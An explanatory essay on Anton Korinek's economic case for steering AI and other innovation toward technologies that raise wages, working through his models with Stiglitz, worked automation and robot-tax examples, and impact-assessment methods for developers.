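# Anton Korinek's case for steering innovation toward technologies that raise demand for labor

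## What is labor-using innovation, and why would its direction be a matter of choice?

Anton Korinek is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence affects wages, jobs and the distribution of income. He argues that society can choose the direction of technological progress and that, for now, it should favor inventions that raise the demand for human work. He calls this steering, which means influencing which technologies people invent and adopt rather than the overall pace of innovation. He often contrasts navigation apps, which let people who barely know a city earn money as drivers, with self-driving cars, which could put drivers out of work.

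Korinek earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007, after some years in the IT and financial sectors, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. He is a professor at the University of Virginia and a leading advocate of changing what AI developers build. He served on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic hired him in March 2026, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). By July he was on leave from Virginia and headed Transformative AI Economic Studies at the company, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

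Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, had drafted their formal model, titled *Steering Technological Progress*, by April 2020 and issued the current version in March 2026. In 2021, Korinek and Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI, published a method for judging particular AI systems. Korinek states the argument most plainly in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an undated policy memo that cites work up to 2020.

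### The terms

Labor demand is how much work employers want to hire at each wage. Klinova and Korinek (2021) point out in *AI and Shared Prosperity* that when it falls, wages drop, jobs disappear, or both. Korinek focuses mostly on wages. A person who loses a job and finds a better one suffers for a while, but he worries about workers whose replacement jobs pay less.

Hence his main definition. An innovation is labor-using if it raises wages and labor-saving if it lowers them. A different pair of terms compares workers with the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the like. An innovation is labor-biased if labor gains proportionately more than capital, and capital-biased if capital gains more. In slides for a January 2022 talk, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) put this in symbols. Let $w_L$ be the wage, $w_K$ the return on a unit of capital, and $A$ a measure of how far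 a technology has advanced. The innovation is labor-using if

$$\frac{dw_L}{dA} > 0$$

and labor-biased if

$$\frac{d(w_L/w_K)}{dA} > 0.$$

An invention can be both labor-using and capital-biased. For example, an economy with a fixed number of workers and machines might have a yearly income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. Suppose an invention raises total income to 120, with 66 going to workers and 54 to owners. Wages have risen by 10 percent, so the invention is labor-using. But the return on capital has risen by 35 percent, and labor's share of income, the fraction that people receive for their work, has fallen from 60 to 55 percent, so the invention is also capital-biased. If workers had ended up with 57, it would have been labor-saving.

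In this economy, an invention that raises total income and benefits labor proportionately more than capital must raise wages. Any labor-saving invention that raises output is therefore capital-biased, but many capital-biased inventions don't lower wages. This makes a falling labor share weak evidence that technology is pushing wages down.

Automation and augmentation, by contrast, describe what a technology does in the workplace. Automation gives a machine a task that a person used to do, while augmentation lets each worker produce more. AI companies like to advertise augmentation, but Klinova and Korinek warn that it doesn't guarantee higher demand for labor. In their example, an AI tool lets each of a firm's workers produce 10 percent more per hour. If 100 workers used to make everything the firm could sell, about 91 can now make the same amount.

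Whether the other nine keep their jobs depends on the product's demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost and it passes all the savings on to customers. With an elasticity of 1, sales grow just enough to keep all 100 workers busy. With an elasticity of 2, the firm needs 110 workers, and with 0.5 it needs about 95. (For a constant elasticity $e$, the number is $100 \times 1.1^{\,e-1}$.) American farming in the 1920s was a case of low elasticity. According to Stiglitz's *Unemployment and Innovation* (2014), farm productivity rose quickly, demand for food did not keep up, and farm incomes declined.

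Automation's effect on demand for labor is just as ambiguous. Automation removes people from a task, but it also makes products cheaper and society richer, and new tasks for people may appear alongside it. Klinova and Korinek cite US evidence that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones for four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement has far outpaced new tasks since about 1990.

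### The argument

Korinek starts from the claim that people decide what to invent, and he calls the contrary view techno-fatalism. Economists have modeled such decisions since the 1960s, when Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson and others asked why firms look for one kind of improvement rather than another. Stiglitz builds on their answer. A firm can try to get more out of its workers or more out of its machines, and more progress on one means less on the other. If its wage bill is twice its capital bill, a 1 percent gain in output per worker saves twice as much as a 1 percent gain in output per machine, so the firm focuses more on output per worker until further gains there become too hard to find. Daron Acemoglu of MIT developed a related theory of "directed" technological change in papers of 1998 and 2002. In both theories, prices and profits already steer innovation.

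The premise that human decisions drive progress supports Korinek against the fatalist, but thousands of firms make those decisions separately, so society as a whole is not choosing the direction. A developer who drops a labor-saving product may leave the market to a rival. The premise therefore helps Korinek's case only if policy or shared norms can influence many developers together. The 2022 slides also include the qualification that human decisions drive progress "for now, at least".

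Korinek also argues that markets do not pick the direction of innovation that is best for people on low incomes. In one of two versions of this argument, the August 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz, competitive firms are assumed to choose whichever technology yields the most output. Economists call the result efficient because nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The only objection in this version is that the process gives no weight to who is poor.

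Stiglitz's 2014 paper goes further, arguing that the market's choice of innovation can be inefficient, so even a person with no interest in equality has a reason to correct it. Each firm takes wages and unemployment as given when it plans its research, but firms' combined choices affect both. When employers pay above the going rate to keep staff motivated, some people are left without work. If machines are also a poor substitute for workers, firms put too much effort into raising output per worker, and unemployment ends up higher than it should be. Stiglitz calls this "labor-saving" innovation, but in Korinek's terms it is augmentation, which may or may not lower wages.

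Neither version implies that officials should choose inventions. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu argues that firms and scientists are best placed to experiment and carry out innovations, but that the overall direction of innovation can be systematically wrong.

Korinek argues that the government should not simply let the market maximize output and then share out the proceeds, because large transfers are expensive and politically hard to sustain. The distributive version of his case depends on this point, since a government that could redistribute income at no cost would have no reason to give up output for a fairer technology. He gives the example of a universal basic income of $10,000 a year for every US adult, which would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, well over half of the federal budget at the time. The cost estimate comes from a 2019 paper by Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad.

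That is the gross cost. The net cost would be smaller because many recipients would pay back some or all of the money in higher taxes. Still, faster growth from AI would not come close to paying for it soon. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, less than a tenth of the basic income's gross cost. They also expect some of that gain to be lost if income shifts from labor to capital, which is taxed less.

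The remaining premise is that jobs give people more than money. They structure the day and provide social ties, status and identity. Korinek cites research in which people who lost their jobs had worse physical and mental health, withdrew socially and saw their families disrupted, with effects even on their children's schooling. Because most people around them kept their jobs, these studies provide little evidence about a society in which everyone works less. Korinek limits his claim to the short and medium run.

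Korinek needs only one of these last two premises. Someone can want to protect work for its own sake even if generous transfers are feasible, or doubt that the transfers will ever arrive without seeing any special value in work. But the two premises support somewhat different goals. Raising wages addresses the concern about income, but for someone concerned about meaning, a better-paid job may be a loss if it reduces the worker to tending a machine. Korinek admits that AI assistants could have that effect.

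### The wage record

As evidence that something has gone wrong, Korinek writes in the memo that the median real wage in the United States rose by less than 10 percent over four decades while output per person about doubled. He repeats the comparison in a later article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, putting the wage increase since 1980 at "barely 10%".

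In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) report a somewhat larger rise in the median real wage, of 16 percent between 1980 and 2017. Over the same years, output per person doubled and the real wages of men with only a high school diploma fell by 6 percent.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of price index, which Korinek does not specify. A "real" wage is a wage divided by some measure of prices. The Consumer Price Index has tended to rise faster than the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which accounts more quickly for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. If one index rises by 0.4 percentage points a year less than another, the real wage calculated with it will be about 17 percent higher after forty years, which turns a rise of 10 percent into one of 29 percent. But no reasonable choice of index would show the median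 wage doubling. The official output figures use yet another price measure, so some of the gap between wages and output comes from the difference in price measures.

It is harder to tell what the gap implies about technology. Acemoglu and his coauthors report that labor's share of income in private business outside farming fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. If output per person doubled while labor's share fell by that much, labor income per person would still grow by about 78 percent. A shift of income from workers to owners of capital therefore cannot explain the difference between 78 percent and 16 percent. Much of that difference must come from high earners pulling away from the middle, and some from benefits that wage figures omit and from the price measures.

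Even the fall in labor's share of income is disputed. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in the institute's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (June 2026) that the share is close to its long-run average of 69 percent. He measures income after taxes and depreciation, and depreciation is large for businesses that replace their computers every few years.

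So the record fits Korinek's concern for less-educated workers better than it fits a story of capital against labor, but it does not show that recent technology has been labor-saving overall. The median wage rose, though slowly, and Korinek names globalization and institutional change among the causes of the slowdown. For evidence of technology that is labor-saving in the strict sense, he relies on Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American communities most exposed to them. This is real evidence, but it covers one technology and comes from comparing places with each other. A national estimate also has to include the gains from cheaper goods, which reach everybody.

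### The levers, and how the United States taxes work

Korinek proposes several ways to steer innovation. Developers could consider the effect on workers when they decide what to build; he thinks many would like to but lack guidance. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, could have a say in which technologies it buys. Public agencies fund a good deal of AI research and could ask applicants how their results would affect different kinds of workers. Governments could tax labor less, or at some point subsidize it. They could also subsidize labor-using inventions directly, and in the INET article Korinek adds that they might impose targeted taxes on technologies that purely replace workers.

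Most of these measures require predicting whether an invention will raise or lower wages, which Korinek concedes is difficult before the invention exists. He supports direct subsidies only where the answer is definite, and the method he devised with Klinova tries to provide such answers. Lower taxes on labor require no forecast, because they make every worker cheaper relative to every machine and let firms decide how to respond.

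Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the effective US tax rate on labor is 25.5 to 33.5 percent, while the rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a task needs either $100 of labor or a machine that costs $110, and both taxes are simple mark-ups on cost. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on the machine, labor costs the firm $125 and the machine costs $115.50, so the firm automates even though the machine uses more resources.

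In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Switching to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to 0.38 percent of consumption, because the extra work also takes people's time and effort.

Taxes on equipment have stayed low since. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates that, after the 2025 tax act, the rate is 3.3 percent on new corporate equipment, 1.8 percent on software and minus 47.2 percent on research and development. The negative rate is a subsidy, so an investor who needs to earn 5 percent after tax can accept a research project that earns 3.4 percent before tax. These figures measure the tax on one additional investment and include no matching rate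 for labor, so they do not extend the earlier series. The research subsidy does not steer the direction of innovation, because it supports an assistant for nurses as readily as a robot that replaces them.

Michel rejects the comparison. A firm deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, and since 2025 it can do the same with most equipment. He considers this equal treatment and attributes the low measured tax rate on machines mostly to the timing of deductions. Payroll taxes do apply only to labor, but he argues that workers bear them through lower take-home pay, so the taxes don't raise the firm's cost of hiring.

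He has a point about the firm's books, but the argument holds completely only if people work just as much when their take-home pay falls. Acemoglu and his coauthors assume that people work less, and that some willing workers can't find jobs. Under those assumptions, the wage is higher than what society gives up when somebody works, so firms automate tasks that would be better left to people. The two sides disagree mainly about how strongly employment responds to taxes, which cannot be inferred from the deduction rules.

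In the same paper, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also show that if firms only choose among existing machines, correct taxes on labor and capital are enough, and there is no reason to interfere with automation as well. But when firms also decide which technologies to develop, and work on automation crowds out inventions that would do more for workers, they find a case for redirecting research even if the taxes are right.

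## When would a society gain from a technology that produces less?

A society can gain from a less productive technology if it cannot redistribute income freely and the technology raises poorer people's earnings enough. Korinek and Stiglitz model how far a policymaker should go in favoring such technologies. Some of their conclusions changed between drafts.

### The planner and the market

Each person in the model owns labor, capital or both. Firms hire these factors of production to make a single good. Output is $F(\ell;A)$, where $\ell$ stands for the total amounts of labor and capital and $A$ for an adjustable feature of the technology, such as the share of tasks that machines perform. People spend all their income, and their marginal utility, the value to them of an extra dollar, falls as they get richer. A planner adds up everyone's utility, with a weight for each person.

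Suppose first that the planner can move income between people at no cost. The best plan is to pick the technology that yields the most output, then divide that output so that an extra dollar would do equal good no matter who received it. At the chosen technology, a small change in $A$ no longer raises output, so $F_A = 0$.

An unregulated market leads to the same technology. Competing firms pay each factor what its last unit adds to output, and they adjust $A$ until no further change would raise profit, which again means $F_A = 0$. But nobody redistributes the income, so people live on what their own labor and capital earn.

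The constrained planner cannot transfer income at all. The only way to help poorer people is to choose a technology that makes the things they own more valuable. In the August 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz show that this planner adjusts $A$ until

$$\sum_i \theta^i\, u_i'(c^i)\,\bigl(F_{\ell A}\cdot \ell^i\bigr) = 0.$$

The last bracket is the number of dollars person $i$ gains or loses when $A$ rises a little. The planner multiplies it by that person's marginal utility, $u_i'(c^i)$, and by their weight, $\theta^i$. Without those two multipliers, the gains and losses would add up to the change in output, which is what firms look at. The planner adds up the same gains and losses as firms do but gives more weight to a poor person's dollar.

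To get firms to make the planner's choice, the government can tax or subsidize $A$. The May 2025 version by Korinek and Stiglitz gives the tax as

$$\tau = -F_{\ell A}\cdot \mathrm{Cov}_i\bigl(u_i'(c^i),\,\ell^i\bigr).$$

$F_{\ell A}$ is the effect of $A$ on the price of each factor (the wage for each kind of work and the return on capital). For each factor, the covariance measures whether the people who own a lot of it are also those for whom a dollar matters most. It is positive for the labor of office cleaners, for example, and negative for capital.

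Suppose raising $A$ further would increase cleaners' wages and reduce the return on capital. The formula multiplies the wage increase by a positive covariance and the fall in the return by a negative one. Both products are positive, so the minus sign in front turns the tax into a subsidy. If everybody owned the same mix of labor and capital, the covariances would be zero and the planner would leave technology to the market.

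If the planner counts everyone equally, the tax in dollars is the expression above divided by average marginal utility and multiplied by the number of people. The revenue goes back to whoever paid it, so the tax affects incomes only through the technology that firms choose.

In an economy with several goods, technology also affects people through prices. The 2021 draft left that part unfinished, but the 2025 version includes a formula that replaces each person's change in earnings with that change minus the change in the cost of what they buy. If poorer people ride buses more than richer people do, an invention that makes bus travel cheaper can deserve a subsidy even if it doesn't raise wages.

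### How much to automate

Korinek and Stiglitz apply the model to automation by assuming that production consists of many tasks, of which machines perform a share $A$ and people the rest. Output is

$$F = \left(\frac{K}{A}\right)^{A}\left(\frac{L}{1-A}\right)^{1-A},$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labor. In this setup $A$ is also capital's share of income, so each task that moves to machines takes its pay with it. If $K$ is 0.4 and $L$ is 0.6, the results are as follows.

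| Share of tasks automated | Output | Labor income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.39 | 0.9998 | 0.610 | 0.390 |
| 0.30 | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| 0.17 | 0.883 | 0.733 | 0.150 |

The market outcome is 0.40, where output peaks. At 0.30, output is about 2 percent lower, workers earn 14 percent more and capital owners earn about 27 percent less.

Lowering the share of tasks automated from 40 to 39 percent reduces output by only 0.02 percent and raises labor income by 1.6 percent, because output barely changes near its maximum while labor income keeps rising. Further reductions in automation lower output more. Going from 31 to 30 percent reduces it by about 0.4 percent, twenty times as much. A planner who gives any more weight to workers than the market does should therefore automate at least slightly less than the output-maximizing share. Even a planner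 who cares only about workers would still automate about 17 percent of tasks, since below that level the loss of output outweighs labor's larger share.

Stopping automation at 0.30 makes sense for a planner who values a dollar for workers about 1.6 times as much as a dollar for owners. With one more percent of tasks automated, owners would gain 0.011 and workers would lose 0.007. In a society with four workers for every capital owner, each owner would earn about 1.7 times as much as each worker at 0.30. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a planner who gives everyone equal weight would therefore choose almost exactly that level.

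These numbers depend on how tasks combine. The formula for output assumes that making machines better at tasks they already perform benefits workers and owners in the same proportion. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of doctors, who diagnose and advise patients. If patients need both services, better automated diagnosis can raise what doctors earn from advice. The two economists also point out that the automated share can fall without anyone holding back machines, because somebody invents new work for people, though they doubt that most inventions would fit the formula so neatly.

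### Why better machines can help workers more than better workers do

Augmentation produces a less intuitive result, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a measure of how easily firms replace one with the other. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Capital and labor are gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. Korinek and Stiglitz consider complements the more plausible case and note that most economists assume it.

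Let $a_K$ and $a_L$ be the productivity of a unit of capital and a unit of labor, and $\sigma$ the elasticity. Then

$$d\ln\frac{w_K}{w_L} = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\; d\ln\frac{a_K}{a_L}.$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the fraction is negative, so wages rise relative to the return on capital when capital becomes more productive, and fall relative to it when labor becomes more productive.

For example, in a clothing workshop where each worker needs a sewing machine, a new technique might let one worker run two machines. Half the workers could then run all the machines, so workers would compete for jobs. If a new machine could instead keep two workers busy, workers would become scarce relative to machines, and wages would rise.

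The effect can be large. Suppose workers and capital owners each earn 25 and the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.5. Doubling the productivity of labor raises output from 50 to 67, but wages fall to 22 while capital income rises to 44. Doubling the productivity of capital also raises output to 67, but wages rise to 44 and capital income falls to 22.

However, wages do not always fall in absolute terms. With fixed amounts of labor and capital, a 1 percent rise in labor productivity changes the wage by $1 - s_K/\sigma$ percent, where $s_K$ is capital's share of income and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If capital's share is 40 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, wages rise by 0.2 percent and the return on capital by 1.2 percent, so the innovation is labor-using but capital-biased. At that capital share, wages fall only if the elasticity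 is below 0.4.

This result is in tension with Korinek's favorite example of a labor-friendly technology, the intelligent assistant that guides a worker through a difficult job. The 2021 draft classifies these assistants as labor-augmenting, and Korinek's article for INET still uses them as the main example of what developers should build. Under the assumption that he and Stiglitz find more plausible, capital owners would gain proportionately more from them than workers would. The assistants could still raise wages, and they may let less-skilled people into better jobs, an effect that a model with one kind of labor cannot capture.

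Ride-hailing apps show how much the classification of a technology can depend on the assumed elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In the April 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz listed Uber and Lyft as labor-using and wrote that the platforms increase the overall demand for labor. Their worked example assumed that capital and labor were gross substitutes. Sixteen months later, they assumed complements instead and wrote that the apps seemed to have increased the effective supply of driving by more than the demand for it, lowering drivers' returns. They cited no data on drivers' pay in either draft.

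Korinek and Stiglitz apply a similar calculation to research in an example from their 2022 slides, where scientists work on either general efficiency or automation. Research on general efficiency always raises wages. Automation research lowers them only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the percentage by which output rises when general efficiency improves by 1 percent. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the elasticity has to be above 2, so automation research can raise wages even when machines and workers are fairly good substitutes.

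### Taxing robots

Robots that replace workers one for one are the extreme case of substitution. Korinek and Stiglitz include them in the 2025 version, and the abstract of the March 2026 version by Korinek and Stiglitz still lists robot taxation among the applications. Output is

$$F = K^{\alpha}(L+R)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the number of robots, each of which costs $\eta$ to produce. In this formula $\alpha$ is capital's share of output. Let $\eta^*$ be the wage in an economy without robots. If robots cost less than that, firms keep adding them until one more worker or robot is worth only $\eta$, and the wage falls to $\eta$. A tax of $\tau$ per robot raises the wage to $\eta+\tau$ as long as firms still use some robots.

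In this example the government hands the revenue to workers. Their total income is

$$(\eta+\tau)L + \tau R = \eta L + \tau(L+R).$$

A planner who cares only about workers wants to make $\tau(L+R)$ as large as possible. The difficulty is that a 1 percent rise in the cost of robots reduces $L+R$ by $1/\alpha$ percent. Setting the effect of a slightly higher tax to zero gives

$$L+R = \frac{\tau\,(L+R)}{\alpha(\eta+\tau)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = \frac{\alpha\,\eta}{1-\alpha}.$$

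The tax makes a robot cost $\eta/(1-\alpha)$. If this is less than $\eta^*$, firms keep using robots. If it is more, the planner's best option is a tax of $\eta^*-\eta$, which is just high enough to price robots out and restores the old wage.

For a planner who cares only about workers, Korinek and Stiglitz give a robot tax of $\eta^*-\eta$, where $\eta^*$ is the wage without robots and $\eta$ is the cost of a robot. By their own condition for the best tax, this is correct only if a robot costs at least $(1-\alpha)\eta^*$. For cheaper robots, the tax is too high. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.4, the wage without robots is \$100 and a robot costs \$30, their formula gives a tax of \$70, but it is correct only for robots that cost at least \$60.

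| Tax per robot | Robots per worker | Wage | Worker's income including revenue | Capital owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 19.3 | \$30 | \$30 | \$406 |
| \$20 | 4.7 | \$50 | \$143 | \$189 |
| \$70 | 0 | \$100 | \$100 | \$67 |

The \$70 tax makes robots too expensive to use, and workers earn \$100 each. With the \$20 tax, each worker earns \$50 but also receives \$93 in tax revenue, and total income is about twice as high as without robots. If robots cost \$80, the best tax would be \$20 and no firm would use them.

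The difference arises entirely because workers receive the tax revenue. If they received none of it, they would want the highest possible wage, and the tax in the 2025 version would be right at any robot cost. Giving workers the revenue lets the planner transfer income, which the constrained planner in the main model cannot do. The example therefore combines steering with redistribution, and when robots are cheap, most of the workers' income comes from redistribution.

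A planner who also cares about capital owners would set a lower tax. The first dollar of tax moves income from owners to workers with almost no loss, so some tax is worthwhile if the planner values a dollar for workers more than a dollar for owners. But the \$20 tax reduces total income per worker from \$436 to \$332, and the planner must also weigh that loss.

### When firms give up output

In the model so far, firms always choose the most productive technology. Korinek and Stiglitz drop this assumption in a part of the model where workers have bargaining power. A specialized production process yields more, but it relies on workers who are hard to replace and can therefore demand higher pay. The firm increases specialization only until the gain in output equals the rise in its wage bill.

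For example, one process might produce \$100 worth of goods per worker but need a specialist who can bargain for \$60. Another might produce \$95 and use anybody willing to work for \$50. The firm keeps \$40 with the first process and \$45 with the second, so it chooses the second, although society loses \$5 of output. A planner who gives enough weight to workers would choose the first, which both pays workers more and produces more.

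Korinek and Stiglitz suggest conveyor belts and the standardized procedures of fast-food restaurants as real examples. These are weak evidence for the theory, because standardization also makes production faster and cheaper, and a firm might adopt it for that reason alone. More bargaining power for workers is also not always good for output, because workers in the model use it partly by supplying less labor. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention that managers may automate too much because they find machines easier to manage than people.

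They similarly argue that employers who face little competition for workers choose technologies that increase their power over pay. The model does not show this, because firms in the relevant section still choose technology according to $F_A=0$, as they do under competition. The section's two examples are contracts that forbid workers to join a competitor and training that is of little use elsewhere.

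### Assumptions

The planner in the model knows which technologies are available and how each would affect every wage. Real policymakers know neither. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that an AI tax designed for a world in which AI replaces workers causes large losses if AI turns out to complement them.

The amounts of labor and capital are also fixed in the main model. Everyone who offers labor finds work, so weak demand for labor lowers wages but not employment. Capital owners do not invest less when returns fall. In the automation example, they lose 27 percent of their income. If they invested less as a result, workers would have less capital to work with and would lose part of their 14 percent gain.

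Korinek and Stiglitz do not estimate how much any actual policy would reduce output or raise wages. The percentages in the examples above follow from chosen values of $K$, $L$ and the elasticities, and they could be far off for a real economy.

Korinek and Stiglitz offer two ways to cope with this uncertainty. A government could commit in advance to taxing or subsidizing an innovation according to its effects, once those are clear. This would give developers a reason to think about those effects early. They also argue that the people building an invention might be able to predict how it will change the demand for labor even when officials cannot.

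## How can one tell whether an AI system raises or lowers demand for labor?

Developers who want to predict how a product will affect workers can start with seven questions that Klinova and Korinek published in 2021 for people with no training in economics. The answers show which workers stand to gain or lose and roughly which effects are large, though they are not precise estimates.

Klinova and Korinek think developers owe the public such an assessment. If society considers it fair for a company to put millions of people out of work, they argue, the burden falls on workers, who must keep retraining, and on taxpayers, who fund the safety net. They would shift some of that burden to the AI industry. They compare the harm from job losses to pollution. A factory's prices leave out the damage from its carbon emissions, just as the price of a labor-saving product leaves out lost livelihoods and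 distressed communities. A tax could correct the factory's prices, but they think its owners have a moral duty to cut emissions even without one, and they hold AI developers to the same standard.

The analogy with carbon is imperfect because nobody gains from the damage that carbon does, whereas a dollar that workers lose in wages usually goes to an employer or a customer. The loss makes society worse off only if the dollar mattered more to the worker, as the constrained planner assumes, or if losing a job does harm beyond the lost pay. Klinova and Korinek rely on both reasons.

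### The seven questions

Their main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions in place of a human agent.

1. **Which workers will the system displace, and where?** It will displace customer service agents, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines. Most have formal jobs with predictable hours and pay.
2. **Which workers will it create demand for, and where?** Chatbot companies will need engineers, salespeople and product managers. These jobs will probably be fewer, because one chatbot company can serve many clients, and most will require a degree.
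3. **Will the company sell more, and will it hire people as a result?** Cheaper customer support may let it cut prices, sell more and hire a few more people of all kinds. It may also offer more support, but the chatbot will do most of that work.
4. **What will happen at its suppliers?** The company will need less office space and fewer workstations, though higher sales would mean more orders for other supplies.
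5. **What will happen at its competitors?** They may lose customers to the cheaper company and cut staff.
6. **What will happen to complementary products and activities?** Klinova and Korinek expect no significant effect.
7. **How will wages adjust?** Former agents will compete for other jobs and push down pay for less-skilled workers. AI engineers will earn more, and so will the company's owners.

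Klinova and Korinek conclude that the chatbot will probably increase inequality. They are less worried about driverless vehicles that deliver groceries. The vehicles would displace gig workers, whose jobs are often insecure and physically hard, but stores would need more people to collect and pack the orders. That work requires similar skills and may be safer, so many of the drivers could move into it. The vehicles would also take over unpaid work from households that now do their own shopping. Losses in other industries would be small and scattered, such as fewer car sales and less business for vendors outside the store.

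Whether a tool that makes workers more productive is good for them often depends on how much sales grow. If each worker produces 10 percent more and the firm passes all its savings on to customers, it can keep all its workers when the elasticity of demand is 1. If it passes on only half of its savings, the elasticity has to be about 2. A developer who advertises a tool as augmenting workers therefore has to find out how the firms that buy it set prices.

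Ride-hailing is harder to judge because the apps affect the supply of labor as well as the demand for it. In his policy memo, Korinek expects an innovation to do more for labor if its market is large, it complements workers, wages make up much of the product's cost, and demand is elastic. He counts Uber and Lyft as labor-using and would leave complaints about the quality of the jobs to regulators. But the apps let almost anyone with a car compete for fares, which is why he and Stiglitz judged them less favorably in their 2021 draft.

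Both assessments could be right. If the number of rides doubles while the number of drivers triples, total demand for driving has grown, but the average driver has a third less work. The newcomers may be better off than in their previous jobs, while established drivers are worse off. Someone answering the seven questions can easily miss this. Klinova and Korinek mention labor supply in the last question, but they discuss only displaced workers looking for new jobs, not a technology that opens an occupation to newcomers.

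### From questions to numbers

Korinek (2022) turned the questions into an accounting method in *How innovation affects labor markets*, a Brookings Institution working paper. He designed it to use data that companies already collect for their budgets and financial plans.

Korinek gives the example of a fictional fast-food chain with \$8 billion in annual revenue, a third of the US market. It employs 200,000 unskilled workers at \$20,000 a year and 2,000 graduates at \$100,000. With a machine that flips burgers, the chain can make the same amount of food with 10 percent fewer unskilled workers, but it must hire 500 more graduates to develop and maintain the technology. The chain cuts its prices by 4 percent and sells 11.1 percent more food. Two-thirds of the extra sales come from competitors.

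| Effect | Change in unskilled jobs |
|---|---|
| The machine replaces restaurant workers | −20,000 |
| The chain needs more workers to serve the extra customers | +20,000 |
| Farms and other food suppliers hire | +2,600 |
| Competitors and their suppliers cut jobs | −16,500 |
| Total | −13,900 |

The chain ends up with as many unskilled workers as before, so its managers could truthfully say that none of their restaurant workers had lost a job to the machine. All the job losses occur at other companies. Korinek cites two studies of industrial robots that found this pattern, with employment rising at the firms that bought them and falling at their competitors.

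Other employers then have to hire 13,900 people, and he assumes that wages fall until they do. He calculates that unskilled workers across the country lose \$223 million a year in pay and that skilled workers gain \$105 million. He seems to have swapped the two groups' income shares in part of the calculation. Switching them back gives a loss of about \$219 million and a gain of about \$128 million.

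Spread over 100 million workers, the loss would be only about \$2 each per year. The people who lose their jobs bear a much larger cost while they look for work, which the example leaves out, although the paper includes a formula for it:

$$T = \frac{w\,U_0}{\gamma + r}.$$

Here $w$ is the yearly wage, $U_0$ the number of people displaced, $\gamma$ the yearly rate at which they find work and $r$ the interest rate. If they take six months on average to find work, $\gamma$ is 2. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the cost is about \$136 million, or nearly \$10,000 per displaced worker.

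The number of jobs lost also depends on the chain's pricing. If it kept its old prices, it would sell no more food than before, and 20,000 unskilled jobs would disappear, compared with 13,900 if it cut prices. Its yearly profit would rise from \$800 million to \$1,150 million without the price cut and to \$1,172 million with it. The cut would also save customers over \$300 million.

Korinek also considers what would happen if every competitor could copy the machine freely. The industry would then replace 60,000 unskilled workers, while lower prices would bring back only 24,400 jobs, including those at suppliers. The net loss would be 35,600 jobs, more than twice the original 13,900, though three times as much of the industry would be using the machine.

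These totals depend heavily on a few guesses. The net loss would be about 9,800 jobs if half of the chain's extra sales came from competitors, and about 18,100 if five-sixths did. A company's marketing department might have a reasonable estimate of that share for burgers, but it is unlikely to have one for a product that nobody has sold before.

### The Partnership on AI's guidelines

The Partnership on AI developed a broader tool. According to its *AI, Labor, and the Economy*, it convened a 23-person steering committee in the fall of 2020 and published a research plan, *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, in May 2021. The plan listed questions that people would need to answer to steer AI toward good jobs.

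That work led to the Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), which Klinova, Stephanie Bell and Sonam Jindal wrote with the committee's guidance. The committee's members by then included Korinek, Acemoglu and staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Frontline workers in the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa also contributed.

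The main tool is a job impact assessment with 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk. Opportunities include creating new paid tasks, giving more people access to formal jobs, and raising the share of a company's revenue that goes to workers. Risks include eliminating a job's core tasks, moving work to less secure jobs, and monitoring workers closely. The assessor goes through the full list, records who would gain and who would lose, and does the same for competitors, suppliers, and clients.

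Several of the signals cover effects of a chatbot that the seven questions do not. A company may train the chatbot on recordings of the agents it will replace, without paying them for the data. Customers may do work for free that agents were paid to do. The remaining agents may get only the difficult or angry callers, which would make their jobs more stressful.

Assessors must mark a signal as present unless they think its likelihood is zero. This rule makes risks hard to overlook, but it also means most products will have many signals of both opportunity and risk. The Partnership says a system with no signals of opportunity cannot justify its risks, but few systems would lack such a signal under this rule.

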